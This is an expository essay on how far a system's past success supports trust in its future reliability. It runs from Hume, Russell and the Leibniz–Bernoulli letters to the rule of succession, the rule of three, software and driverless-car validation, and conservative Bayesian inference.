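# Past success as evidence of future reliability when the environment changes

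## What a track record assumes about the world

A track record is a system's or method's past successes and failures. Banks use track records to decide on loans, hospitals use them to choose equipment, and drivers rely on them when they cross a familiar bridge. In each case, people infer that what worked before will work again. Philosophers call inference from observed cases to unobserved ones *induction*, and they have argued about its justification since the eighteenth century. Statisticians have worked out how much support a given number of successes provides, as long as certain conditions stay fixed. Most practical problems with track records arise because those conditions change. Surroundings change, engineers modify systems, and sometimes the people a system is meant to stop learn how it works and adapt.

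### Hume's argument

In his 1748 chapter *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, David Hume asks what argument leads from the fact that bread has nourished him in the past to the expectation that the next piece will too. The missing premise is that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognizes two kinds of argument and finds that neither can establish this premise.

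Logic can prove a claim only when denying it is a contradiction, and the course of nature could change without contradiction. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Nobody expects this to happen, but anyone can clearly conceive of it, and logic alone cannot rule it out.

Arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is circular, since it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in dispute. Bertrand Russell restated this objection in 1912, in the chapter now available as Standard Ebooks' *On Induction*. He argued that we have experience only of past futures, meaning days that once lay ahead and then turned out much like the days before them, and not of future futures, which still lie ahead.

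Claiming probability instead of certainty helps less than one might hope. Someone could grant that the next piece of bread might be poisonous and claim only that it probably won't be. Henderson reviews several such attempts and suggests that the ones using probability theory still assume uniformity in their choice of a probability model.

Hume doubted that reason could justify inferring the future from the past, but in practice he was "quite satisfied" with learning from experience, and he put the habit down to custom. His doubt applies equally to the sunrise and to a stockbroker's winning streak, so it gives no reason to trust one less than the other. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular lock or medicine needs a way to tell good records from bad ones, and has to take some induction for granted to get started.

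Hume observes that the hidden nature of a thing can change while its appearance stays the same. He writes that this "happens sometimes, and with regard to some objects", and asks why it might not happen always and to all objects. His observation also raises a narrower question. If we grant that people learn from experience, what should they conclude from a good record when they also have a positive reason to expect change?

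Russell's swan example, in the same Standard Ebooks chapter, shows how such a reason works. A man who has seen many white swans and knows nothing else relevant may reasonably think it probable that all swans are white. A second man who has seen the same swans, but also knows that colour varies a good deal in many animal species, should be much less sure. Russell calls this extra knowledge a fresh datum. It does not show that the first man reasoned badly, because a probability is always relative to a body of evidence.

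Knowledge of who might interfere is also new evidence. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, compare two forecasts of Halley's Comet made forty-one years ahead, one in 1945 for its return in 1986 and one in 2020 for its return in July 2061. Astronomers' models and instruments have improved since 1945, but Ćirković and Walker have less confidence in the later forecast because many governments and private companies may be able to knock the comet off course by 2061. They think there are grounds for disbelieving that nature is uniform, whereas Hume suspends judgement, and they expect the whole universe to become less predictable as more of it comes under intelligent control. That generalisation is doubtful, because people also use control to make things more regular, as when a dam evens out a river's flow. The comet example needs only the much narrower claim that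 a forecast about an object becomes less reliable when someone gains both the power and a motive to move it.

### Words for stability and change

A process is *stationary* when its probabilities do not change over time. A well-maintained roulette wheel, for example, has the same chance of landing on red in March as in October. *Stationarity and differencing*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, applies the definition to the mean, variance and other statistical properties of a series. The quantity that stays constant need not be the one observed directly. A town that gains about a thousand people a year has no constant population, but its yearly gain may be roughly constant, and a forecaster can work with the gain. The textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* states the general condition that any prediction requires assuming that *something* does not vary with time.

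Observations are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when each comes from the same probability distribution and none affects any other, as with repeated rolls of one die. They are *exchangeable* when reordering them does not change their joint probability. Henderson gives the example of an urn of black and white balls, where drawing white then black is as probable as drawing black then white.

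Ćirković and Walker describe a toy universe in which someone turns over a card, puts it back and reshuffles before the next turn. Those draws are i.i.d. If the dealer instead goes once through a shuffled pack without putting cards back, the draws are still exchangeable but no longer independent, since the three of hearts cannot come up twice. If the dealer keeps going through the pack without reshuffling, the same sequence repeats forever. Exchangeability then fails over the long run, but prediction is easier than in either of the other cases. The future can therefore be predictable even when exchangeability fails, but a bare count of outcomes leaves out relevant information.

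Of these conditions, exchangeability comes closest to what people ordinarily assume when they trust a record. If people know the mix of balls in an urn and put each ball back after drawing it, they learn nothing about the next ball from earlier draws. If they don't know the mix, each white ball is some reason to expect another. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if it came from independent draws like these, with the mix unknown. Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's premise that the past resembles the future. It is a demanding assumption because it treats the order of results as irrelevant. If a machine failed ten times in its first month and has not failed in the eleven months since, anyone reassured by the timing of those failures is not assuming exchangeability.

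*Drift* is change in the environment that does not depend on what the system does. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of customers whose preferences change slowly with trends. In the notation of *The Window Dilemma* (2026), observation $i$ comes from a distribution $D_i$, and drift has occurred when $D_i \neq D_j$ for two times $i$ and $j$. The change may be sudden or slow, and it may recur, as when public transport use shifts between weekdays and weekends.

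Researchers often use the word "drift" more loosely, to include changes that people make in response to the system. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, illustrates gradual drift with fraudsters who adapt their techniques over months until a detection model works less well. Fraudsters who change their methods to get past a detector are responding to it, whereas a shop's customers would have changed their tastes whatever its forecasting software did. An *adaptive opponent* is an agent that observes a system's behaviour and changes its own to defeat it.

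The broadest term is *distribution shift*, which means any difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it handles later. Drift, an adaptive opponent or a change of place can cause it. An early example comes from Hume's *Of Miracles*, where an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports he hears of frost. Hume thinks the prince reasoned justly. In a note he adds the inhabitants of Sumatra, who have always seen liquid water at home but have never seen water in Muscovy in winter. Their record is long, unbroken and correct about Sumatra. Even careful extrapolation from it would not have led them to expect ice, because water stays liquid as it cools until it reaches the freezing point, and then turns hard.

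Developers of machine-learning models face the Sumatrans' problem whenever they release one. They usually train the model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that the measured accuracy holds for later cases only if people are right to predict that those cases will resemble the test data. Statistical learning theory assumes this resemblance by treating samples as i.i.d. or exchangeable, but a good test score cannot confirm that assumption for cases nobody has yet seen. Spelda and Stritecky are especially concerned with what they call non-benign environments, where adversaries generate data to differ as much as possible from the data the model was tested on.

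### Four ways a good record can mislead

A track record can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because success in a small sample may be luck. Someone with no skill has one chance in 32 of correctly calling five tosses of a fair coin. If 32 such people try, on average one will finish with a perfect record, and others will seek that person's advice. The luck can run out even if nothing in the world changes. A longer record reduces this risk, since long perfect runs are less likely to happen by chance.

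A longer track record does not correct for a change in the environment. The old cases may have been representative of conditions that no longer hold, and collecting more of them only adds detail about the past. *The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) gives the best-known illustration. A chicken comes to expect food when it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck.

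The chicken's trouble was not a small sample. Its evidence went back as far as its life did, and on the last morning it had more evidence than ever before. Nor had the chicken altered its way of forecasting. It is tempting to treat the man as an adaptive opponent, because he is an agent and he has a plan, but he does not study the chicken's expectations in order to defeat them. He would presumably have killed it on the same day if it had expected nothing. The story therefore illustrates drift, of the sudden sort. (Had he waited until the chicken was trusting enough to catch, it would be a story about an adaptive opponent.)

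Whether a process looks stable depends on the level at which one describes it. Perhaps the man always meant to feed the chicken and then eat it, in which case his plan never changed, and someone who had watched him raise earlier chickens could have predicted the killing. Russell says that a more refined view of nature's uniformity would have been useful to the chicken. He compares the rule that unsupported bodies fall, to which balloons are an exception, with the laws of motion and gravitation, which account for both falling bodies and rising balloons. But the conditions did change relative to the chicken's evidence, which was limited to its own feedings.

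A change in the system itself can do as much damage as a change in its surroundings. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack, and Windows machines that received it crashed. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, put the number at 8.5 million devices. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update partly because four earlier deployments of the same type of content, one in March and three in April, had performed as expected. It also relied on a round of testing in March and trusted an automatic checker.

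CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows why those successes were such weak evidence. The template for this type of content had 21 input fields, but the code that filled them supplied only 20 values. In every earlier release, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never had to look up a value there. One of the July releases set a specific criterion for that field. The software then tried to read the missing value, ran past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Four hundred successes with the wildcard would have been no better evidence than four, because none would have triggered the flaw.

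Someone could also easily have missed the change, because the update was configuration data and the program code on customers' machines was the same as the day before. A track record applies to an *operating context*, meaning the current version of the system and the conditions in which people use it. In this case, a new data file was enough to create a different context.

The remaining danger is an opponent who has watched the system succeed and adapts to it. Such an opponent looks for the system's weak points, whereas drift exposes them only by chance. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz remarked that people, unlike deer and hares, find new tricks. The system's successes can help to cause its failure, because each blocked attempt gives an attacker some information about what does not work, and a widely used defence is worth more effort to beat.

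### A filter with a perfect record

Suppose a company uses a filter to screen its incoming e-mail for attacks. The filter has stopped all 10,000 attacks received so far, and investigators have checked the mail by hand to confirm that none went uncounted. This example ignores harmless messages that the filter blocked by mistake. The company wants to know the filter's *failure probability*, the chance that it misses one randomly drawn attack under stated conditions.

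The conditions are hard to state. The next attack may come from the same mixture as the first 10,000, like another ball from the urn. But attackers' methods may have been shifting for reasons unrelated to this filter, or the filter's maker may have installed a new version last night. The attackers may also have spent 10,000 attempts learning what the filter blocks by noticing which messages never get a reply. The count is 10,000 out of 10,000 in every case, so the company cannot tell from the count alone how confident to be that the filter will stop attack number 10,001, or the 10,000 attacks after that.

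## Leibniz and Bernoulli on whether counting can settle the future

Leibniz made his remark about deer and hares while arguing with the English philosopher John Locke, who traced all knowledge to experience. The remark comes from the preface to Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a book-length commentary on Locke that Jonathan Bennett put into plainer English in 2005. Leibniz began writing the book in the summer of 1703. That October the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote to him about a theorem on how well observation can reveal an unknown probability, and by December Leibniz had replied with objections. He was therefore thinking about the limits of experience in the book and the letters at the same time.

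Bennett explains in *Leibniz's New Essays* that Leibniz left the *New Essays* unpublished partly because he had hoped to draw a reply from Locke, who died at about the time Leibniz finished. The book was not published until 1765. Bernoulli died in August 1705 with his book incomplete, and it was not published until 1713.

### Hunters and generals

Leibniz agrees with Locke that nobody would know anything without the senses. But he argues that the senses supply only instances, and that no number of instances can show that a general truth must hold. The Greeks, the Romans and every other nation they knew of had always found that day turns into night and back within twenty-four hours. They would have been wrong to think that this happens everywhere, because it does not near the North Pole. Leibniz adds that even in their own countries it need not continue forever, since the sun may one day cease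 to exist.

Leibniz thinks animals rely only on past instances, so when a new situation looks like an earlier one, they expect the same thing to follow. He likens them to "simple empirics", people who rely on regularities without being curious about what explains them. An empiric expects a repetition whenever a case resembles earlier ones in the respects he has noticed, but he cannot tell whether the same reasons are at work. Leibniz says this is why people can trap animals so easily. A hare that has used the same gap in a hedge every night will use it again after someone has hung a snare there, because the gap looks the same and the hare never knew what made it safe.

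Leibniz observes that even people who have grown cunning with age go wrong when they rely too much on their past experience, as has happened to various people in civil and military affairs. They forget that the world changes and that people find hundreds of new tricks. Deer and hares, by contrast, were in his view no craftier in his day than they had been long ago.

A hunter who sets his grandfather's snares is reasoning like an empiric too, since he may have no idea why hares run where they do. He catches hares anyway, because each new hare knows no more about snares than his grandfather's hares did. A general who repeats the ambush that won his last three battles reasons exactly as the hunter does. His record may be just as good, but some of the enemy escaped each time and described the ambush to their officers. Old methods keep working on prey that does not learn, and they stop working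 on people who do. Neither the hunter nor the general can find out which kind of opponent he has by going through his list of successes. (Whether real prey is so unteachable is a separate question. The argument needs only some opponents who learn and some who don't.)

Leibniz thinks it reasonable to expect that the future will usually fit the past, but this expectation can fail without warning if the factors that produced the regularity change. He thinks the wisest people therefore look for the reason behind a regularity when they can, so that they know when to allow for exceptions. Someone who knows that day and night come from the rotation of a tilted earth can work out at which latitudes and in which weeks of the year the pattern breaks down, which a Roman could not have done from a thousand years of recorded sunrises alone.

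The words "when they can" leave out many cases. Nobody in 1703 could say why one man died at thirty and another at eighty, but governments that sold annuities still had to price them. Bernoulli had been working for years on what to do when the reasons are unknown.

### Bernoulli's theorem

In the letters collected as *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing* (Leibniz and Bernoulli), Bernoulli compares throwing dice with predicting which of two men will live longer. With two dice, anyone can work out how much more likely a seven is than an eight by counting the ways each can fall. The ways a man of twenty or a man of sixty might die are impossible to count, but one can observe many such pairs of men. If the younger man outlived the older in a thousand cases, and the older outlived the younger in five hundred, Bernoulli would conclude that the first outcome is twice as probable as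 the second.

Bernoulli says that even the stupidest person knows by instinct that more observations mean less danger of error. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how sure people could become, so that however long they counted, they could never be more than, say, three-quarters sure of having found the true ratio. He proved that there is no such limit.

In modern terms, suppose that an event has the same probability $p$ on every trial, and that the trials are independent. Let $X_N$ be the number of times it happens in $N$ trials. Then for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

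$$\lim_{N \to \infty} P\left(\left|\frac{X_N}{N} - p\right| < \varepsilon\right) = 1.$$

Mathematicians call this result the law of large numbers. In it, $p$ has the same value on every trial.

Bernoulli, in *The Art of Conjecturing*, proves the theorem by counting combinations. He supposes that an event can happen in $r$ ways and fail in $s$ ways, all equally easy, so its probability is $r/t$, where $t = r + s$. He then considers $nt$ trials. The terms in the expansion of $(r+s)^{nt}$ give the number of ways to get no failures, one failure, two failures and so on. The largest term is the one for $nr$ successes, where the observed ratio equals the true ratio $r/t$, and the terms shrink on either side of it. For any $c$, a large enough $n$ makes the terms within $n$ places of the largest add up to more than $c$ times the sum of all the others. Those central terms are the cases in which the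 observed ratio falls between $(r-1)/t$ and $(r+1)/t$.

Bernoulli illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones. Someone who does not know these numbers draws one token at a time, notes its colour and puts it back. For the calculation, Bernoulli writes the three-to-two ratio as 30 to 20, which sets the limits for the observed share of white tokens at 29/50 and 31/50, or 58 and 62 per cent. After 25,550 draws, that share is more than a thousand times more likely to lie inside the limits than outside. The odds rise to ten thousand to one with 31,258 draws and to a hundred thousand to one with 36,966, so each tenfold increase in the odds takes another 5,708 draws.

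These figures are far higher than necessary. In the foreword to his translation, *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), Oscar Sheynin reports that the statistician Karl Pearson thought them crude enough to ruin anyone who applied them. A calculation with the normal distribution reduces the first figure to about 6,500.

Bernoulli also proved something slightly different from what he wanted. As Schneider (1984) points out in *The Role of Leibniz and Jakob Bernoulli for the Development of Probability*, the proof starts from a known ratio and shows which counts are probable. Someone who studies deaths has the count and needs to infer the ratio. Bernoulli believed he had solved this reverse problem as well, and Sheynin credits Thomas Bayes, later in the century, with seeing that the two problems differ. Leibniz doubted whether human deaths resemble draws from an urn at all, but he did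 not raise this distinction.

### New diseases

Leibniz replied in December 1703 that nature follows patterns, but only for the most part. New diseases keep breaking out, he wrote, and however many deaths someone has recorded, nature may still change in future. In terms of the theorem, his objection is that $p$ may change.

Beeley (2025), in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, connects this doubt with Leibniz's wider philosophy. Leibniz held that any contingent event depends on infinitely many circumstances, which no finite number of trials can determine. He had also found as a lawyer and diplomat that the same circumstances seldom recur, so one case could rarely serve as a model for another.

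Bernoulli had a good answer to the point about infinity. The ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter has no exact expression in finite numbers, yet Archimedes had shown that it lies between 223/71 and 22/7, which is close enough for practical use. Leibniz replied in November 1704 that the comparison fails because continuing the calculation of π always gets nearer to the truth, whereas adding more years to a record of diseases may not. He was right, since π keeps the same value however long the calculation takes.

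In April 1704 Bernoulli replied mainly with the example of an urn. If a human body takes the urn's place, he wrote, since the body contains the tinder of diseases as the urn contains pebbles, observation will show how much nearer to death an old man is than a young one. This explains the theorem well but does not answer Leibniz, who had questioned exactly that substitution. In his book Bernoulli argues instead that the ratio of diseases must be as determinate as the ratio of tokens in an urn, because whatever God has made he has also determined. But a quantity can be fully determined and still vary, as the time of sunset does between June and December even though it is settled for every day of the year.

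Bernoulli then concedes that if diseases multiply with time, people must make new observations, just as they would if the tokens in the urn changed. He adds that anyone who used modern deaths in London or Paris to work out how long people lived before the biblical Flood would go badly wrong. Norbert Meusnier, in his notes to *Quelques échanges* (Bernoulli and Leibniz, 2006), a French edition of the letters, calls Leibniz's remark very judicious. He comments that Bernoulli's method is valid only in a stationary setting, and that Bernoulli's reply in effect says the same.

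Bernoulli treats the need to count again as a small concession, but it is a serious one. It means that old counts stop applying at some point, and he offers no way to tell when. It is easy to see that London's burial records might not apply to people who lived before the Flood, but harder to judge whether records from ten years ago still apply.

Suppose that someone makes 25,550 draws from Bernoulli's urn, which is then swapped for one with two white tokens to every three black. After another 2,800 draws, the overall share of white would typically still be just above 58 per cent, inside Bernoulli's limits, although the new urn gives 40 per cent. With 36,966 draws before the swap, the share would typically stay inside the limits for about 4,100 draws after it. A longer record makes the overall share slower to reflect a change. Anyone who looked at the latest few hundred draws separately would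 notice the change, but the theorem gives no reason to do so, because it treats all draws alike.

Even someone who knew when to restart the count would need years to finish it. A town with 500 deaths a year would take 51 years to supply 25,550 of them, and 13 years to supply 6,500. A new disease could easily arrive before then. Schneider observes that Bernoulli simply assumed the probability would stay stable for long enough.

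### Curves through points

Leibniz's other objection would hold even if the world never changed. When astronomers work out a comet's path from sightings, they assume the path is a conic section, such as an ellipse or parabola, or some other simple curve. But infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Leibniz proves this by starting with a regular curve through all the points and choosing a new point that lies between them but off the curve. Some other regular curve passes through the old points and the new one. Since there are infinitely many places to put the new point, there are infinitely many such curves.

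A small example shows what this means for prediction. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on the straight line $y = x$. They also lie on

$$y = x + k\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

for every value of $k$, because the added term is zero at all four points. At $x = 4$ the line gives 4, and the curve with $k = 1$ gives 28. Both fit the record perfectly.

Leibniz compares observed cases to points, and the law inferred from them to a curve drawn through those points. A constant death rate is one curve through the mortality records. Another matches it for every year so far but doubles next year. On this view, a new disease need not break any law of nature, because the true law may always have included the change.

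Bernoulli thought the comparison nearly irrelevant, but he answered it. He wrote that five points on a parabola support the parabola better than four do, because the fifth excludes infinitely many curves that pass through the first four but not the fifth. This is correct, since in the example a fifth point at (4, 4) rules out every value of $k$ except zero. But multiplying the added term by $(x-4)$ produces infinitely many curves that fit all five points. Bernoulli admitted that any conjecture of this kind would be flimsy unless the curve was simple. He believed that it was, "since we see everywhere that nature follows the simplest paths". He left the exchange about curves out of his book.

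The appeal to simplicity lets people choose one curve, which they cannot do by counting alone, and anyone who extends a trend line relies on something like it. But Bernoulli justifies it by what people have seen nature do so far. He is using a track record to justify trust in track records, the circularity Hume described some forty years later. His principle also works better for comets than for people, because people can have a motive to take a complicated path. A general who knows that the enemy expects the simplest manoeuvre, for example, has a good reason to try another.

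### What each man allowed the other

In practice, Leibniz and Bernoulli were closer than their arguments suggest. Leibniz conceded in his first reply that an estimate from experience, though never perfect, could be useful and sufficient. Bernoulli asked only for what he called moral certainty, a probability so close to certainty that nobody can tell the difference.

Bernoulli also didn't think that a bare count should settle everything. One of his rules for making conjectures concerns three ships, one of which is reported lost. By number alone, each is equally likely to be the lost ship, but someone who remembers that one of them was rotting, poorly rigged and under a new captain should suspect that one. Likewise, a man of twenty will probably outlive a man of sixty, but if the young man is sickly and lives recklessly, the older man may have good reason to expect to outlive him. Leibniz wanted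 people to look for reasons of this sort.

Bernoulli's counts also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide which cases are similar before counting them. To estimate how likely a man named Titius is to die within ten years, Bernoulli looks at three hundred people of the same age and constitution, two hundred of whom died within that time. He presumes that the future will follow the ratio observed in similar circumstances.

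Leibniz later softened his doubts. In a 1714 letter to Louis Bourguet, he accepted that people should turn to experience when they lack prior reasons. His example was judging that a baby is equally likely to be a boy or a girl because the world has nearly equal numbers of each. He wrote that what happens most often is also most feasible "in the present state of things", a qualification that allows for new diseases to change these frequencies.

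The same letter contains a mistake that supports the case for counting. Leibniz claims that two dice are as likely to total twelve as eleven, because each total can come about in only one way. But eleven can come about in two ways, since either die can show the six. In the preface to the *New Essays*, he had compared experiments to the checks that catch errors in a long calculation, and a thousand throws of the dice would probably have revealed his error here.

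## The view that a long clean record is strong evidence while conditions hold

Bernoulli's theorem did not show how to infer what will happen next from an observed count. Later mathematicians worked this out, and safety engineers use their results to judge aircraft software, nuclear shutdown systems and driverless cars. These engineers can accept Leibniz's point that new diseases break out, because they treat the stability of conditions as a separate question. They hold that while conditions stay stable, a long clean record is strong evidence, and that its strength can be calculated.

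### What exchangeability commits people to

De Finetti's theorem gives the best reason for calculating at all. Suppose the company with the e-mail filter treats the filter's results as exchangeable, and would do so however many attacks arrived. De Finetti proved that its probability for any particular list of $n$ results with $k$ failures must have the form

$$P = \int_0^1 q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, dF(q).$$

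Here $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$ is the probability of that list if the filter misses each attack independently with probability $q$, and the distribution $F$ describes how the company spreads its belief over the possible values of $q$. So anyone who considers the order irrelevant has to reason as if the filter had one fixed but unknown failure probability, and treat the record as evidence about it. They don't have to believe that such a probability exists in nature.

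The assumption allows for both crude and ingenious attacks, provided that they keep arriving in the same proportions and in no particular order. It also guarantees that a clean result never lowers confidence that the filter will succeed next time, because each clean result makes high values of $q$ less credible.

The words "however many" limit the theorem to sequences that can be extended indefinitely. A single deal from a shuffled pack is also exchangeable, but each red card makes the next one less likely to be red. The theorem does not cover this case because the sequence cannot go beyond 52 cards.

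### Laplace's rule of succession

To get numbers out of the theorem, the company has to choose $F$, its *prior*, meaning its distribution of belief before it sees the record. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally credible. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\, dq = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

and the probability of $n+m$ in a row is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of $m$ more successes after $n$ have already occurred:

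$$P(m \text{ more} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With $m = 1$ this becomes $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the *rule of succession*. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident, which is close to what Leibniz thought about causes.

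For the filter, $n$ is 10,000. The probability that it stops the next attack is 10,001/10,002, or about 99.99 per cent. The probability that it stops all of the next 10,000 is 10,001/20,001, or just over 50 per cent. For the next 90,000, it is about 10 per cent.

These answers are consistent because a clean record of 10,000 attacks cannot rule out a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. A filter with that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the record. It would almost certainly stop the next attack, but it would miss one on average over another 10,000. People who hear "10,000 out of 10,000" may well think of the next attack, but a company that plans to keep the filter for years needs the answer for the longer run.

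The uniform prior is not the only one that gives an even chance. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. They represent complete ignorance with a different prior and find that the probability of the program running for a further time $t$ without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, which is one half when $t$ equals $t_0$.

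### The rule of three

Some statisticians prefer to avoid priors altogether. They look for the failure probability at which a record this clean would be a surprise. If the filter misses each attack with probability $q$, its chance of stopping all $n$ is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After $n$ successes and no failures, $3/n$ is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability. For the filter, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

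Such a bound means that if $q$ were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that $q$ lies below the bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on either. With a uniform prior the two numbers are nearly equal, so the misreading does little harm here, but with other priors they can differ widely.

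### When failures must be extremely rare

Under the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials are enough to support a modest claim, such as a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the level of safety to be shown, which becomes a problem for systems whose failures kill people.

Littlewood and Strigini took their main example from civil aviation, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They note that a system that just met this target would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the formula above, an engineer with no other information can give the system an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing only after seeing it run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

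The other evidence Littlewood and Strigini considered helps less than engineers might hope. If a development method has produced ultra-reliable software in all ten projects that used it, the rule of succession gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again, and even this assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, they would not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

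Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the means of judging its results could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

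Driverless cars raise the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they matched or beat the safety of American drivers in 2013.

| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles without the event for 95% confidence of being at least as safe | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
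| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column uses the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The last column allows for some accidents and gives the distance needed for cars that really are 20 per cent safer to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to cover the distance given for deaths. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving alone.

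Distances that looked hopeless then are now partly within reach because companies have put the cars into service. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, have covered 271 million miles without a driver. That is almost the distance in the first row, but it would support the claim about deaths only if nobody had died along the way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a gap that wide should be detectable within a few million miles. The record is therefore strong evidence about common events such as crashes, but still thin evidence about rare ones such as deaths.

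### Starting from what engineers already believe

Before an aircraft's first flight, the failure probabilities from 0 to 1 are not all equally credible, because engineers know how they designed the system and what they checked. If they could put that knowledge into the prior, they would need fewer trials. But a prior covers infinitely many possible values of $q$, and an engineer who picks a curve for convenience may assume far more than the evidence supports.

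Researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to deal with this. The engineer states only what he can defend about the prior. The mathematician then finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. If even that prior supports the claim, so does any other prior the engineer might reasonably have held.

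Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND problem. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Call that target rate $\varepsilon$ and the human rate $p$. In the worst case, the 90 per cent sits exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the other 10 per cent sits just above $p$, where a clean record does least to expose an unsafe car. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

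$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}.$$

In this case, confidence reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, reaching it takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's.

In the first case, most of the confidence existed before the car was driven. A car that only just missed the human standard would have had a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the clean record raises confidence only from 90 per cent to 95. Anyone who relies on the shorter distance has to justify the initial 90 per cent, perhaps by pointing to a simple emergency braking system that engineers have verified separately.

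### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) focus on how likely cars are to get through the next year without a mishap. A regulator deciding whether the cars may operate that year needs to know this, but does not need a precise figure for their failure probability. If the cars complete the year without a mishap, the longer record can justify a longer or larger trial. Bishop and colleagues call this process *confidence bootstrapping*.

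In the simplest case, engineers are 90 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous design faults, so that $q$ is exactly 0. They assume nothing about how the other 10 per cent is distributed across values of $q$ above 0. The system then handles $n$ cases without a mishap, and they want to know the chance that it will handle $5n$ more.

In the worst case the remaining 10 per cent sits at a single value of $q$. Write $x = (1-q)^n$ for the chance that a system with that failure probability would have produced the clean past. Its chance of getting through the past and the future together is $x^6$, so the confidence in a clean future is

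$$R = \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,x^6}{0.9 + 0.1\,x}.$$

$R$ is lowest, at 0.94, when $q$ is about $0.37/n$. A faulty system with that failure probability has a 69 per cent chance of a clean past but only a 16 per cent chance of then getting through $5n$ more cases. $R$ is higher when $q$ is larger, because the faulty system would probably have failed already, and when $q$ is smaller, because it would probably get through the later cases too. For example, $R$ is 0.995 when $q$ is $3/n$ and 0.979 when $q$ is $0.05/n$.

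The engineers can therefore be at least 94 per cent confident in a failure-free future five times as long as the clean past, however they distribute the remaining 10 per cent of their belief. Laplace's rule gives about 17 per cent for the same record and future. The difference comes entirely from the prior. A uniform prior gives the exact value $q = 0$ no probability, so confidence in an unbroken future run shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. With 90 per cent on $q = 0$, that confidence never drops below 90 per cent while the record stays clean.

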